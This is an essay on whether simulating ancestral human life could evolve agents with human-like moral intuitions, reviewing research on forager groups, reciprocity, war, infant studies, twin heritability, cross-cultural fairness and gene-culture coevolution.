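Volkov proposes starting much earlier, with *Homo heidelbergensis*, a human species of the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago). Several writers on the origins of morality agree on this period. Volkov lists studies that modellers could use to set the size of groups, who belonged to them, how unequal they were and how often they fought. The list is useful, but some of the evidence is indirect. For example, one of its sources on networks, Robert Kelly's survey of foragers, mostly describes people of the last few centuries.

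Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, explain why recent foragers can be a poor guide to ancestral life. Farmers and states took over many of the richest places to live, such as the Nile valley, and trade and conquest changed the foragers who remained. Reports from 1928 and 1965 describe hereditary leaders among the !Kung of southern Africa who were said to own the waterholes, although the !Kung are the usual example of people without rulers. Group sizes also vary more than the commonly cited average of about 25 suggests. Nine !Kung camps counted in 1964 had between 9 and 117 residents, and some Mbuti camps in central Africa had as many as 250.

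Singh and Glowacki conclude that by about 120,000 years ago, some people probably lived in large, settled and unequal communities while others lived in small, mobile bands. They make a good case that ancestral societies varied, but the composite also requires knowing how common each kind was, which is much harder to find out. They also say that evidence is limited for earlier periods, which are the ones that interest Volkov. Anyone choosing features for a simulation therefore has to work with a range of possible pasts.

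### Kin, companions and children

Hill, Walker and colleagues analysed who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies (*Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, 2011). The average person lived in a band of 28 adults. Adult brothers and sisters often lived together, but most band members were not genetically related. Hill and colleagues therefore think that helping relatives can't explain why foragers cooperate so much.

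A mixture like this could produce the intuition that relatives come first but that we also owe something to companions. In a simulated band of close relatives, selection would favour a good deal of helping under Hamilton's rule but little that resembles friendship, while in a band of strangers there would be no selection for favouring family. The mixture may also affect how groups treat each other. According to SMU's account of the study, it reduces the hostility between groups that is common in other apes. This makes sense if people have a brother in one neighbouring band and a daughter in another.

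Adults also depend on each other to raise children. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that human mothers could not raise such slow-growing children alone. Babies relied on several carers, and the babies who were better at reading and engaging other people's feelings got more care. On this account, long childhoods helped to produce sympathy as well as the urge to protect the helpless.

Foragers share childcare. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of central Africa, unrelated camp members together were as involved with children as siblings were. Among the Agta, the best predictor of who cared for an unrelated child was whether the two families looked after each other's children, which suggests that some of the care is an exchange between parents. These findings support Hrdy's premise about shared care, but they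 don't test whether shared care made babies better at reading feelings.

Making children helpless killed off all 20 of Spronck and Berendsen's simulated societies, so helplessness alone is not enough. A simulation of Hrdy's idea would also need adults who could take turns caring for children, and babies who differed in how well they attracted help.

### Partners who can leave

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that human morality began when people came to depend on finding food together. Anyone who needed a partner to get food had a reason to care about the partner's welfare and to be a good partner too. In an experiment by Tomasello and others, three-year-olds were more likely to divide rewards equally if they had worked together to get them, while collaboration made no such difference to chimpanzees. Three-year-olds have learned a lot from adults, so the experiment doesn't show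 that this tendency evolved, but Tomasello's theory does predict it.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber put more weight on the freedom to change partners. Suppose two hunters kill an animal worth 10 units, and chance decides which of them divides it. Each hunter divides half the time, so over many hunts each averages 5 units whatever the usual split is. A hunter who gets a bad offer can refuse it and look for someone else. If searching means losing 1 unit, leaving is worth 4, so the hunter will refuse any offer below 4. If searching means losing 4 units, an offer just above 1 is enough. Offers therefore move towards half as searching gets easier.

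The same reasoning covers unequal contributions, which the cake model can't. If one hunter is twice as productive as most, other people will offer that hunter more than half, and a partner who insists on an equal split will end up hunting alone. Many people do think that whoever did most of the work deserves the larger share.

This seems to contradict D'Arms and colleagues' finding that greedy agents used their freedom of choice to find modest partners to exploit. But modest agents in the cake model accept whatever is left and never leave. Choice of partners produces fairness only if weak agents can use it too. A simulation in which strong agents choose and everyone else waits to be chosen might produce exploitation instead.

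### How much gossip is enough?

People can't choose partners well unless they know something about them. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund built mathematical models of indirect reciprocity, in which someone who helps one person later gets help from another. This process could produce both a strong concern for one's own reputation and the intuition that cheats don't deserve help.

A simple version has two types of agent. Helpers help everyone except known cheats, and cheats help nobody. Giving help costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver. In each round, every agent has one chance to give and one to receive, and *q* is the chance that a potential giver knows the receiver's reputation. When almost everyone is a helper, a helper pays *c* and receives *b*. A cheat pays nothing and receives *b* only if the giver doesn't know about it, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Helpers do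 better when

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If help costs 1 and is worth 3, the threshold is one-third.

| Chance of knowing a partner's reputation | Helper's payoff | Cheat's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 2.85 |

Indirect reciprocity therefore survives at 50% and fails at 5%. But passing the threshold only protects helpers who are already common. If the rest of the population are cheats, helpers need to make up more than

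*c*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(*b* − *c*))

of the population before they do better. At 50% knowledge this is half the population. At 90% it is only about 6%, so a few families of helpers might be enough to get started.

The threshold helps explain why group size could matter. Suppose an agent can keep track of 150 others and meets members of its group at random. It will know half of the partners it meets in a group of 300, but only 5% in a group of 3,000. In a band with 28 adults, everyone would know everyone. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* emphasises that foragers also dealt with many people outside their own band. They would have needed gossip to learn those people's reputations. If group size mattered only through its effect on reputation, a designer could therefore choose a larger group than the real one and make up for it with better gossip.

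However, knowing reputations doesn't guarantee generosity. Sharing stayed rare under Spronck and Berendsen's public reputation system, where agents had to evolve rules for using the information, while helpers in the simple model start with such a rule.

### Weapons against bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks the weak learned to control the strong. In many recent foraging societies, people mock or avoid a man who tries to dominate them, and in extreme cases they expel or kill him. Boehm argues that this went on long enough to affect human evolution. This treatment would have favoured people who resented bullies and people with enough self-control to avoid being punished for bullying. Weapons would have helped the weak, because a small person with a spear can kill a large one who is asleep.

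*The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Phillips, Li and Kendall, 2014) compares the same simulation with and without weapons. In each run, 40 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations, using eight strategies drawn at random from a list of 25. With weapons, an agent got into a dispute whenever the defections in its games, by either side, reached a total of 200. Each dispute had a 5% chance of killing the agent.

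With weapons, the 14 cooperative strategies lasted 5.6 generations longer on average, while the 11 uncooperative ones lasted 8.8 generations less. The strategy of always cooperating gained the most, lasting 48 generations instead of 24. It outlasted every other strategy when the chance of dying in a dispute rose to 15%.

The experiment shows well how to test one feature, but it is a weak test of Boehm's account. The researchers assumed that defection leads to deadly quarrels, which is much of what needs explaining. The "weapons" are only a small risk of death, so a disease that killed agents after enough arguments would have had the same effect. Every agent also faces the same risk, so the model has no strong individuals for the others to resist.

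The historical evidence is also mixed. Hereditary leaders among the !Kung don't fit the picture of foragers who tolerated no superiors. *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* proposes that people in the last Ice Age deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality because life differed so much between seasons. If so, selection may have favoured the ability to defer as well as the urge to rebel. That would fit Curry's finding that societies generally approve of deference to superiors. A simulation in which everyone was always equal could fail to produce the ability to defer.

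### Choi and Bowles on war

Fighting for one's group is dangerous, and everyone in the group benefits whether or not they fought. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how a willingness to fight could evolve. Their agents can be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards others. Only "parochial altruists", the agents that are both altruistic and hostile, fight.

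The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents, and a quarter of the agents move to a random group each generation. Altruists give up 0.01 in payoff to produce benefits worth 0.02, which their whole group shares equally. Tolerant agents gain from peaceful contact with tolerant agents in other groups. Within a group, altruism and hostility both lower an agent's payoff, so selection among members works against both traits.

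When two groups meet, the chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant agents in one multiplied by the share in the other. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other are tolerant, 40% of their meetings are peaceful and 60% are hostile. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second are fighters, that chance is 20%, so 12% of all their meetings end in war. The second group then has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If the second group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children replace the dead.

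*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* specifies that every agent starts out tolerant and selfish, so altruism and hostility can appear only by mutation. Over long runs, the population spent most of its time in one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruists | 4% | About 67% |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | About 75% |

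The simulated population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor hostility would have lasted without the other. Agents fought only if they had both traits, and those who were hostile but not altruistic gained nothing from their hostility and lost the benefits of peace.

In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of Choi and Bowles's estimate for real foragers. So the result doesn't depend on an unrealistic amount of killing, but it does depend on other settings. Larger groups or more migration made both war deaths and parochial altruists rarer. Killing more of the losers made both more common, and a 20-point difference in fighters already kills half of them. Choi and Bowles say they have not shown that humans inherit a tendency to make war, only that it could have evolved this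 way if it exists.

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version of this story implausible. They consider the cultural version, in which preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, a more open question. In one of their studies, 193 fans of two rival German football clubs could pay to help fellow fans and harm the other side. Fans who were more altruistic paid more, as did those who favoured their own side more strongly. Each tendency improved the prediction of how much they paid, as the model requires. Unexpectedly, people's bias also varied with which other group was involved. Agents in the original model can't make that distinction, because they are hostile to all outsiders or to none.

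A designer may want to leave war out of the simulation, but if Choi and Bowles are right, agents that evolve without it could be less willing to make sacrifices for their own group.

### Hunger, disease and injury

Sharing food is a form of insurance. Suppose a hunter succeeds on three days out of ten. On his own, he will get no meat in about 17% of five-day periods. If six such hunters share everything they catch, the chance that all of them fail for five days running is about 1 in 44,000. This benefit could favour the intuition that people who are lucky ought to help those who aren't.

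The calculation assumes that each hunter's luck is independent of the others'. In a drought, all six go hungry together and need friends elsewhere or food they can take by force. Choi and Bowles cite research that identifies natural disasters and shortages as the most important correlates of war among foragers. Scarcity can therefore encourage either generosity or violence, depending on whether it affects everyone at once. A simulation that got the total amount of food right but distributed shortages incorrectly could produce the wrong moral dispositions.

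Insurance also attracts people who would rather not work. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby, 2019) says that *free rider* is one of the concepts people use to evaluate character. Agents can't evolve to treat free riders differently from people who were unlucky unless they can see how hard others tried, as well as how much food they brought home.

Disease may affect morality through disgust as well as through inbreeding. Disgust helped people avoid illness by keeping them away from rotting food and signs of infection, and many people also feel it at conduct they consider immoral. It is hard to establish whether one feeling grew out of the other. Simulated agents that never get ill would have no use for disgust and probably wouldn't evolve it.

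Many programs don't distinguish injury from hunger. Spronck and Berendsen's agents had a single health score, so they couldn't have evolved to treat a broken arm as worse than a stolen meal. An agent needs a body that can suffer lasting damage to evolve that distinction.

The table lists all eight candidates.

| Feature | Intuition it may produce | How it would do so | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
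| Small groups of kin and non-kin | Family comes first, but companions have claims too | People depend on both for years | Hill and colleagues on 32 societies |
| Long childhood and shared care | The helpless deserve care | Babies who engage several carers survive more often | Childcare among the Agta and BaYaka |
| Joint foraging with choice of partners | Shares should match contributions | Badly treated partners leave | Experiments on children and chimpanzees |
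| Gossip and reputation | Cheats don't deserve help | Known cheats get less | The threshold *c*/*b* |
| Weapons and alliances | Bullying is wrong | The weak can punish the strong | Simulation by Phillips and colleagues |
| War | People owe loyalty to their own group | Groups with more fighters replace others | Simulation by Choi and Bowles |
| Scarcity and risk | The lucky should help the unlucky | Sharing works as insurance | Food sharing in vampire bats |
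| Disease and injury | Incest is wrong, and wounding is worse than theft | Infection and inbreeding reduce fitness, and wounds can last | Children raised together in kibbutzim |

Most of this evidence shows that the feature existed or that it could favour some useful behaviour, but very little shows that the feature produced the intuition paired with it. The kibbutz evidence comes closest, because unrelated people show the predicted aversion where it serves no purpose.

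### Ernst's case for ancestral structure

Simple models of fairness often give different results when their details change. In *Explaining the social contract*, the philosopher Zachary Ernst agrees that this is a serious weakness, but argues that simulating the groups our ancestors lived in might give stable results. If he is right, including more features of ancestral life would make a simulation more reliable as well as more realistic.

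Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets a more demanding standard of success. Because people behave fairly in many situations, a good explanation should work for a whole class of "fairness games", including the prisoner's dilemma and dividing a cake. In each, players who care only about their own payoff could end up with an unfair result. The fair result must also be efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Efficiency does little to determine what is fair, though, because any division that uses up the whole cake is efficient, even one that gives all of it to one player.

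Ernst's examples show how hard the standard is to meet. Fair division becomes more likely when a population consists of fairly isolated groups with the right amount of migration between them. So does cooperation in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. But this structure doesn't prevent cooperation from collapsing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because when a single defector moves into a cooperative group, defection soon takes over.

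Ernst's 2005 paper doesn't test any particular ancestral structure, and Singh and Glowacki's evidence suggests there was more than one. Ernst's proposal would be more convincing if it required the same result across the plausible range, from camps of 9 people to camps of 250 and from egalitarian bands to bands with hereditary leaders. A disposition that evolved in all of them wouldn't depend on which account of the past is correct. The parochial altruists probably wouldn't meet this requirement, since they become rarer as groups grow.

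### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct way to test whether a feature is value-relevant is to remove it and see whether the agents' dispositions change. Researchers would first run the full simulation many times, since chance alone makes runs differ. They would then remove gossip, for instance, and repeat the runs. If guilt became much rarer, gossip was probably helping to produce or maintain it.

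Researchers who remove features one at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose agents cooperate 80% of the time when they have both gossip and repeated meetings with the same partners, 78% without gossip, and 79% without repeated meetings. Both features look unimportant, but if removing both reduces cooperation to 5%, then either one alone is enough to keep cooperation high. Researchers therefore need to remove features in pairs as well.

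Features can also strengthen each other. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* describes an earlier model by Bowles in which shared access to scarce resources reduces what altruists lose by being generous, and war favors groups with many altruists. Together, these can sustain altruism. The anthropologist Robert Boyd said this may explain why altruism lasts but not how it began. To test whether a feature helps altruism begin or only helps it last, researchers could remove the feature from the start in some runs and only after altruism has spread in others.

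Removing each of the eight features alone gives 8 versions of the simulation, and removing each pair gives 28 more, for a total of 37 including the full version. Running each version 35 times, the number calculated earlier for a good chance of seeing a 1-in-12 outcome, would take 1,295 runs. At 6 × 10³³ operations per run, the total would be about 8 × 10³⁶ operations. Researchers would have to do most of this work with much simpler agents, then check a few important results with more detailed ones.

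Researchers would also have to check that a feature they removed was really gone. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* warns that many models said to produce cooperation without kin selection have "unwittingly rediscovered" relatedness. If offspring stay near their parents, neighbours will be relatives even when agents can't recognise kin. A researcher who removed only the ability to recognise kin could wrongly conclude that kinship didn't matter. Measuring how related the agents are in every version of the simulation would guard against this mistake.

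Removing some features has side effects. Without disease, more agents survive and the population grows, which makes reputations harder to follow. Without childhood, generations are shorter, so selection acts over more of them in the same time. Researchers can hold the population and the number of generations constant, but they can't separate every effect. They could also vary a feature at random instead of removing it, as in Jakobi's minimal simulations. This would show whether agents need the feature to be predictable.

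### Comparing the agents with people

If changing a feature changes the agents' dispositions, that feature matters in the simulation. To find out whether it also mattered in human history, researchers have to compare the agents with people, using data that wasn't used to design the simulation. If designers adjusted the amount of gossip until agents felt guilty as often as humans do, the match would be no evidence that the amount was right. It would be more convincing if the same agents also felt less guilty about accidents than about deliberate harm, as people tend to, without having been adjusted to do so.

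The kibbutz suggests an even better test. Researchers could let incest avoidance evolve among agents that grow up with relatives, then raise unrelated agents together and see whether they also avoid mating with each other. A model that simply prevented siblings from mating would fail, because it would not reproduce the mistake people make when they sexually avoid unrelated people they grew up with.

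Researchers could use the variation that Böhm and colleagues found for the same purpose with war. They could give their agents several neighbouring groups, some old enemies and others trading partners, and check whether the agents' hostility varied as people's does.

Without tests like these, a designer can easily keep adding features until the wanted result appears. Suppose none of the features has any real effect, but each has a 5% chance of seeming to produce guilt in a small set of runs. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one seems to work is 64%. The designer could then describe that feature as an important part of ancestral life, because some forager society nearly always has it.

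Spronck and Berendsen reported the versions that failed, so readers could see how much adjustment it took to produce sharing. Designers could go further and publish the simulation's features, settings and standard of success before the first run. They should also report the results of every version they try.

Even if a simulation produced moral dispositions without being rigged to do so, how humans acquired them would remain uncertain. *On the Original Contract* counts five uses of "can" in one passage by Skyrms on how cooperation spreads, and says that models like his offer "how possible" explanations. Two simulations with different features could both produce guilt, and at least one of them would then differ from the way humans acquired it.

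Designers also know a great deal about human morality before they begin, so they may unintentionally choose features that lead to familiar intuitions, even if they never look at the data reserved for testing. They could avoid this by using the simulation to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has yet done on people, publishing the prediction, and then doing the experiment.

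## How much of human morality comes from culture and upbringing?

A simulation of natural selection can produce only the moral dispositions that people inherit. If people learn most of their morality from parents, neighbours and laws, even an accurate simulation of ancestral life would leave that part out. The obvious way to look for inherited morality is to study babies, since they have had the least time to learn.

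### Babies and helpers

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies choosing at random would favour the helper that strongly about once in 660,000 experiments, so many people took the result as evidence of an inborn moral sense.

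Other laboratories had trouble repeating this finding. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats well-known infant experiments, then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, with a final sample of 567 babies aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Lucca and colleagues reported in 2025 that 49.3% of the babies who saw the helper and the hinderer chose the helper.

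McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it is hard to tell what went wrong with the project. Babies may not have the preference, the hill may be a poor way to detect it, or the pandemic may have affected the babies. But a preference anywhere near as strong as the one in the 2007 study should have shown up across so many laboratories.

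Measuring where babies look has had more success than measuring what they reach for. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that babies looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, but it is harder to interpret, because a baby may look longer at something it likes or at something that surprises or confuses it.

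The infant studies therefore support an inborn moral sense much less strongly than they seemed to in 2007. They don't show that people learn morality either, because some inherited traits, such as beards, appear late. A tendency to side with helpers could likewise emerge at age three without anyone teaching it.

### What twins can and can't show

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes are the likely reason. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes, is

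heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

Suppose the correlation for generosity is 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Heritability is twice the difference, or 40%. Subtracting that from the identical twins' 45% leaves 5% for the shared environment, which includes having the same parents. The other 55% of the variation comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

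Those invented numbers are fairly typical. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* reports that genes usually account for 30 to 60% of the variation in psychological traits and the shared environment for less than 15%. It also finds that separate heritable motives, principled and opportunistic, underlie how strongly people react to injustice. *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients* found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in their altruism towards each of three kinds of recipient. The estimated effect of the shared environment was small, and the true effect could be zero.

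Twin studies have long-standing critics. Charney (2021), in *Is This the "Golden Age" of Behavioral Genetics?*, complains that decades of such studies have convinced people that almost all human behaviour is heritable, however cultural it looks. One common objection is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would make genes look more important than they are. Another is that mothers may see their identical twins as more similar than they are, a problem for studies such as *The prosocial personality and its facets*, which relies on mothers to describe their seven-year-olds.

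Even perfect estimates would have a more basic limit. Heritability measures differences between the people in a study, and those people usually belong to one society. Almost everyone in a Japanese twin study speaks Japanese. A study of how well they speak it couldn't show that they all learned it from the people around them, because nobody in the sample grew up speaking Spanish instead. Likewise, if everyone in a study grew up believing that slavery is wrong, the study can't show where that belief came from.

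The small effect of the shared environment suggests that one ordinary home does about as well as another. Every twin in these studies had a home, so the result is no evidence that a child could do without one.

### Fifteen societies and a sum of money

To study the effect of culture, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an unfair split, in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. University students around the world had played the game in much the same way, offering 40 to 45% of the money on average and rejecting offers of 20% about half the time.

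The small-scale societies varied far more. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average, and rejected only one of the ten lowest offers. The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, offered more than half. No society behaved as if everyone cared only about money, so they all seem to have something in common. But a designer who wanted to know what humans consider a fair offer would get quite different answers in Peru and Indonesia.

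Genetic differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation, since offers also varied within a single group. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, people in a large camp offered 40% and people in small camps offered 27%. Across the 15 societies, offers and contributions were higher where people bought and sold more and where daily life rewarded cooperation. Hunting whales, for example, requires a crew and rules for dividing the whale. A later study by the same researchers, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), again found more fairness where people bought more of their food, and more punishment in larger communities.

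These are correlations, so fair-minded societies may find it easier to build markets. Either way, a simulation that stopped with small bands of foragers might produce agents that consider a quarter of the money an acceptable offer.

### Does it matter if he meant it?

Most people in Europe and North America judge a deliberate harm more harshly than an accidental one, and many psychologists assumed that everyone does. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. Participants heard stories about a man who hit someone, took someone's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. Versions of the stories differed in whether he acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether he had a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it.

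On average, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by five, though the effect varied a great deal. If people had a 50% chance of calling an accidental act "very bad", they would have about an 83% chance of saying the same of a deliberate one.

| Story | How much intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement |
|---|---|
| Theft | 20 |
| Poisoning a well | 7 |
| All four stories together | 5 |
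| Breaking a food taboo | 1.5 |

Intent affected moral judgments most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people consider it improper in some contexts to speculate about others' thoughts.

But people on Yasawa, like nearly everyone in the study, did excuse a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No group excused a man who hit someone because he sincerely believed it was right.

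Barrett has since argued against dividing societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021), he and Saxe point out that the combination of story and society explained about twice as much of the variation as differences between societies in the overall weight they gave to intent. They also discuss people in Madagascar who believe that incest brings crop failures and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related, but who readily distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose.

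People everywhere seem able to take intentions into account, but culture strongly influences when they do. Barrett and Saxe accept that people in different places can judge the same act very differently, and they cite an analysis that found that societies with tight kinship are less forgiving of mistakes. One possible reason is that when a killing is a matter between two families, compensation is more urgent than working out what the killer intended.

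The variation is a problem for standard C, which requires agents to share humans' particular intuitions. Agents that forgave a man for poisoning a well by mistake would match people in Los Angeles but not many people on Yasawa. Curry's finding that 60 societies approve of the same kinds of cooperation doesn't solve this problem, because societies can agree that poisoning a well is wrong and still disagree about whether a man who did it by mistake is to blame.

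### How a custom can change genes

Genes and culture also affect each other, a process called gene-culture coevolution. Cultural practices change which genes selection favours, and genes affect which cultural practices spread. The standard example is milk digestion. Most adult mammals can't digest milk well, but genes that let adults digest it became common in some human populations after they began to keep cattle.

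Something similar could have happened with morality. Suppose a society punishes people who break its norms, and each punishment reduces a person's expected number of surviving children by 1%. It punishes slow learners five times in their lives and ready learners only twice, but ready learners spend time and energy attending to other people's rules, which reduces their expected number of surviving children by a further 1%. In the table, someone who avoids both losses has a fitness of 1.

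| Society | Fitness of ready learners | Fitness of slow learners |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Punishment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Punishment and twice as many norms | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Punishment leads selection to favour genes for ready learning, which it would otherwise remove. If children simply inherit their parents' type, ready learners would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years. A population of ready learners can in turn maintain more norms, and with twice as many norms the same change would take only about 170 generations.

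When a society punishes people who break its norms, those who learn norms readily do better, whatever the norms are. This is true whether the society punishes people for hoarding food or for refusing to take part in a massacre. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" makes this point in its title. Competition between groups might remove the most harmful norms, but many arbitrary ones would survive.

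If this process was important, much of what humans inherited is a readiness to adopt local rules and feel bad about breaking them. Consistent with that idea, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people judged wrongs less severely if they happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of them. The paper notes that several evolutionary accounts would predict this pattern, so it isn't strong evidence for any one of them. But agents that inherited only this readiness would be as good or bad as the society that raised them.

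### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits what people can inherit. The human genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, at two bits per letter. It differs from the chimpanzee genome at roughly 35 million single letters, which hold at most 70 million bits. Recording their positions would take several times as many bits, and inserted and deleted stretches add more, but most of the differences probably have no effect on behaviour.

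Genes can't list moral judgements one by one, because there are too many possible situations. If situations differed in only 26 yes-or-no features, such as whether the act was deliberate and whether the victim was a relative, there would be about 67 million of them. At one bit per verdict, right or wrong, a full list would take up nearly all of the 70 million bits. With 33 features, it would need 8.6 billion bits, more than the whole genome holds. Real situations differ in far more ways than that.

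A program of a few gigabytes can specify far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful structure, as one commenter points out on *The heritability of human values*, an online essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. The commenter was replying to another who had concluded that people must learn almost everything. Rule 30, a cellular automaton, produces intricate patterns from very simple instructions, and a single inherited rule that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm would settle a vast number of cases. The calculation rules out an inherited list of verdicts on individual cases, but it leaves room for hundreds of quite specific rules.

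Genes can also depend on the environment for information, a point Miller credits to Cosmides and Tooby. Their account of incest avoidance illustrates this. A genome can't specify in advance who a person's siblings will be, but it can encode a short rule against mating with whoever that person grew up with, and the person's childhood determines whom the rule covers.

The limit on genome length may itself affect the values that agents develop in a designer's simulation. If simulated agents had genomes of unlimited length and lived in a simple world, selection could gradually encode a separate response for each situation they met. They might behave well there but not know how to act anywhere else. A short genome makes agents depend on general rules and learning, as humans do.

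### A few drives or many specific values?

Byrnes believes that genes supply a reward system and that people learn most of their desires through it. In his view, the brain tries things, notices what feels good or bad, and develops desires accordingly. His example is a person who likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. Nobody has a separate gene for each of these. Genes probably affect the person's taste and sense of beauty, and a first kiss by the river might explain why they like it in particular. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

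Shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form, is similar. They argue that human values are many small learned tendencies, each active in particular situations, which grow out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". One of their main arguments is that genes can't simply connect a child's concept of death to fear, because the concept forms during learning, in neurons that nobody could have predicted. The same would be true of the concept of cheating. Genes could more easily attach a feeling to something simple that the senses can detect, such as the sound of crying.

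Miller thinks this treats people far too much like blank slates. He argues that evolution has given humans and other animals specialised systems for detecting kin, catching cheats and choosing mates, and that the heritability of values supports this. Heritability also tends to rise as people grow up, whereas he would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest. He adds that genes have never needed access to a finished brain, because if they had, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either. Genes build slightly different versions, and the versions that work better spread.

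Pope replies that shard theory doesn't deny the influence of genes. He guesses that they explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He asks how they do this, given that inborn circuits can't easily find learned concepts. Byrnes also offers an explanation for the rise with age. A child with an inborn attraction to authoritarian ideas may never encounter any at home, but as an adult she will come across them and find them appealing.

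Heritability therefore can't settle the dispute. Suppose some people inherit a stronger discomfort at the sight of suffering. They would learn to help more often, and a twin study would find that altruism is heritable, although nobody inherited altruism as such. Miller's case is stronger where researchers can identify a particular cue and a particular response, as in the kibbutz, but few moral intuitions have evidence that good. The two sides also disagree less than they first seem to, since Byrnes calls the inborn circuitry "rather complex and intricate" and would not have used the word "crude".

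One advantage of a simulation is that its designers wouldn't need to know how genes attach a feeling to a learned concept, because selection would have to produce a mechanism. But they would need to make the problem as hard as it is in real evolution. If every agent stored its concept of cheating in the same place, a mutation could link anger directly to that place, and the agents' anger might then work quite differently from ours.

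### What the simulation would have to contain

If Byrnes or Pope is right, the agents need bodies, or an equivalent, that give them hunger, pain and comfort to learn from. They also need a childhood among others who react to what they do. Selection would have to produce less, perhaps only a few dozen drives. Some researchers would rather copy those drives into a machine than evolve them again. If Miller is right, the simulation needs a long period of selection in a world with real kin, cheats and rivals, because each shaped a separate tendency. Its agents would still need a childhood, since genes that rely on information from the environment don't work without it.

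Kwa's idea of giving newborns ready-made memories looks risky on either view, because somebody would have to write memories that contain whatever a child normally gets from being fed, scolded and forgiven.

The cross-cultural evidence suggests a requirement that neither side of that dispute covers: to produce the intuitions of people in a modern city, a simulation may also need thousands of years of markets, courts and religions. The computation required depends on how many people must be simulated. Roughly 100 billion people have been born since farming began. If they lived for 30 years on average, simulating all of their brains would take about 10³⁵ operations, some 16 times the estimate for the previous 2 million years. Simulating a society of 10,000 people for 10,000 years would take about 3 × 10³⁰, or 30,000 times fewer. But 10,000 people might never develop courts or banks, which exist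 largely because strangers have to deal with each other.

The agents would also need some way to pass on what they learn, so that each generation can start with the last one's rules and change a few of them. None of the simulated societies described so far has more than a rudimentary version of this. When agents in the guilt model imitate a successful neighbour, they copy one of six strategies that the designers wrote, and they can't invent new ones.

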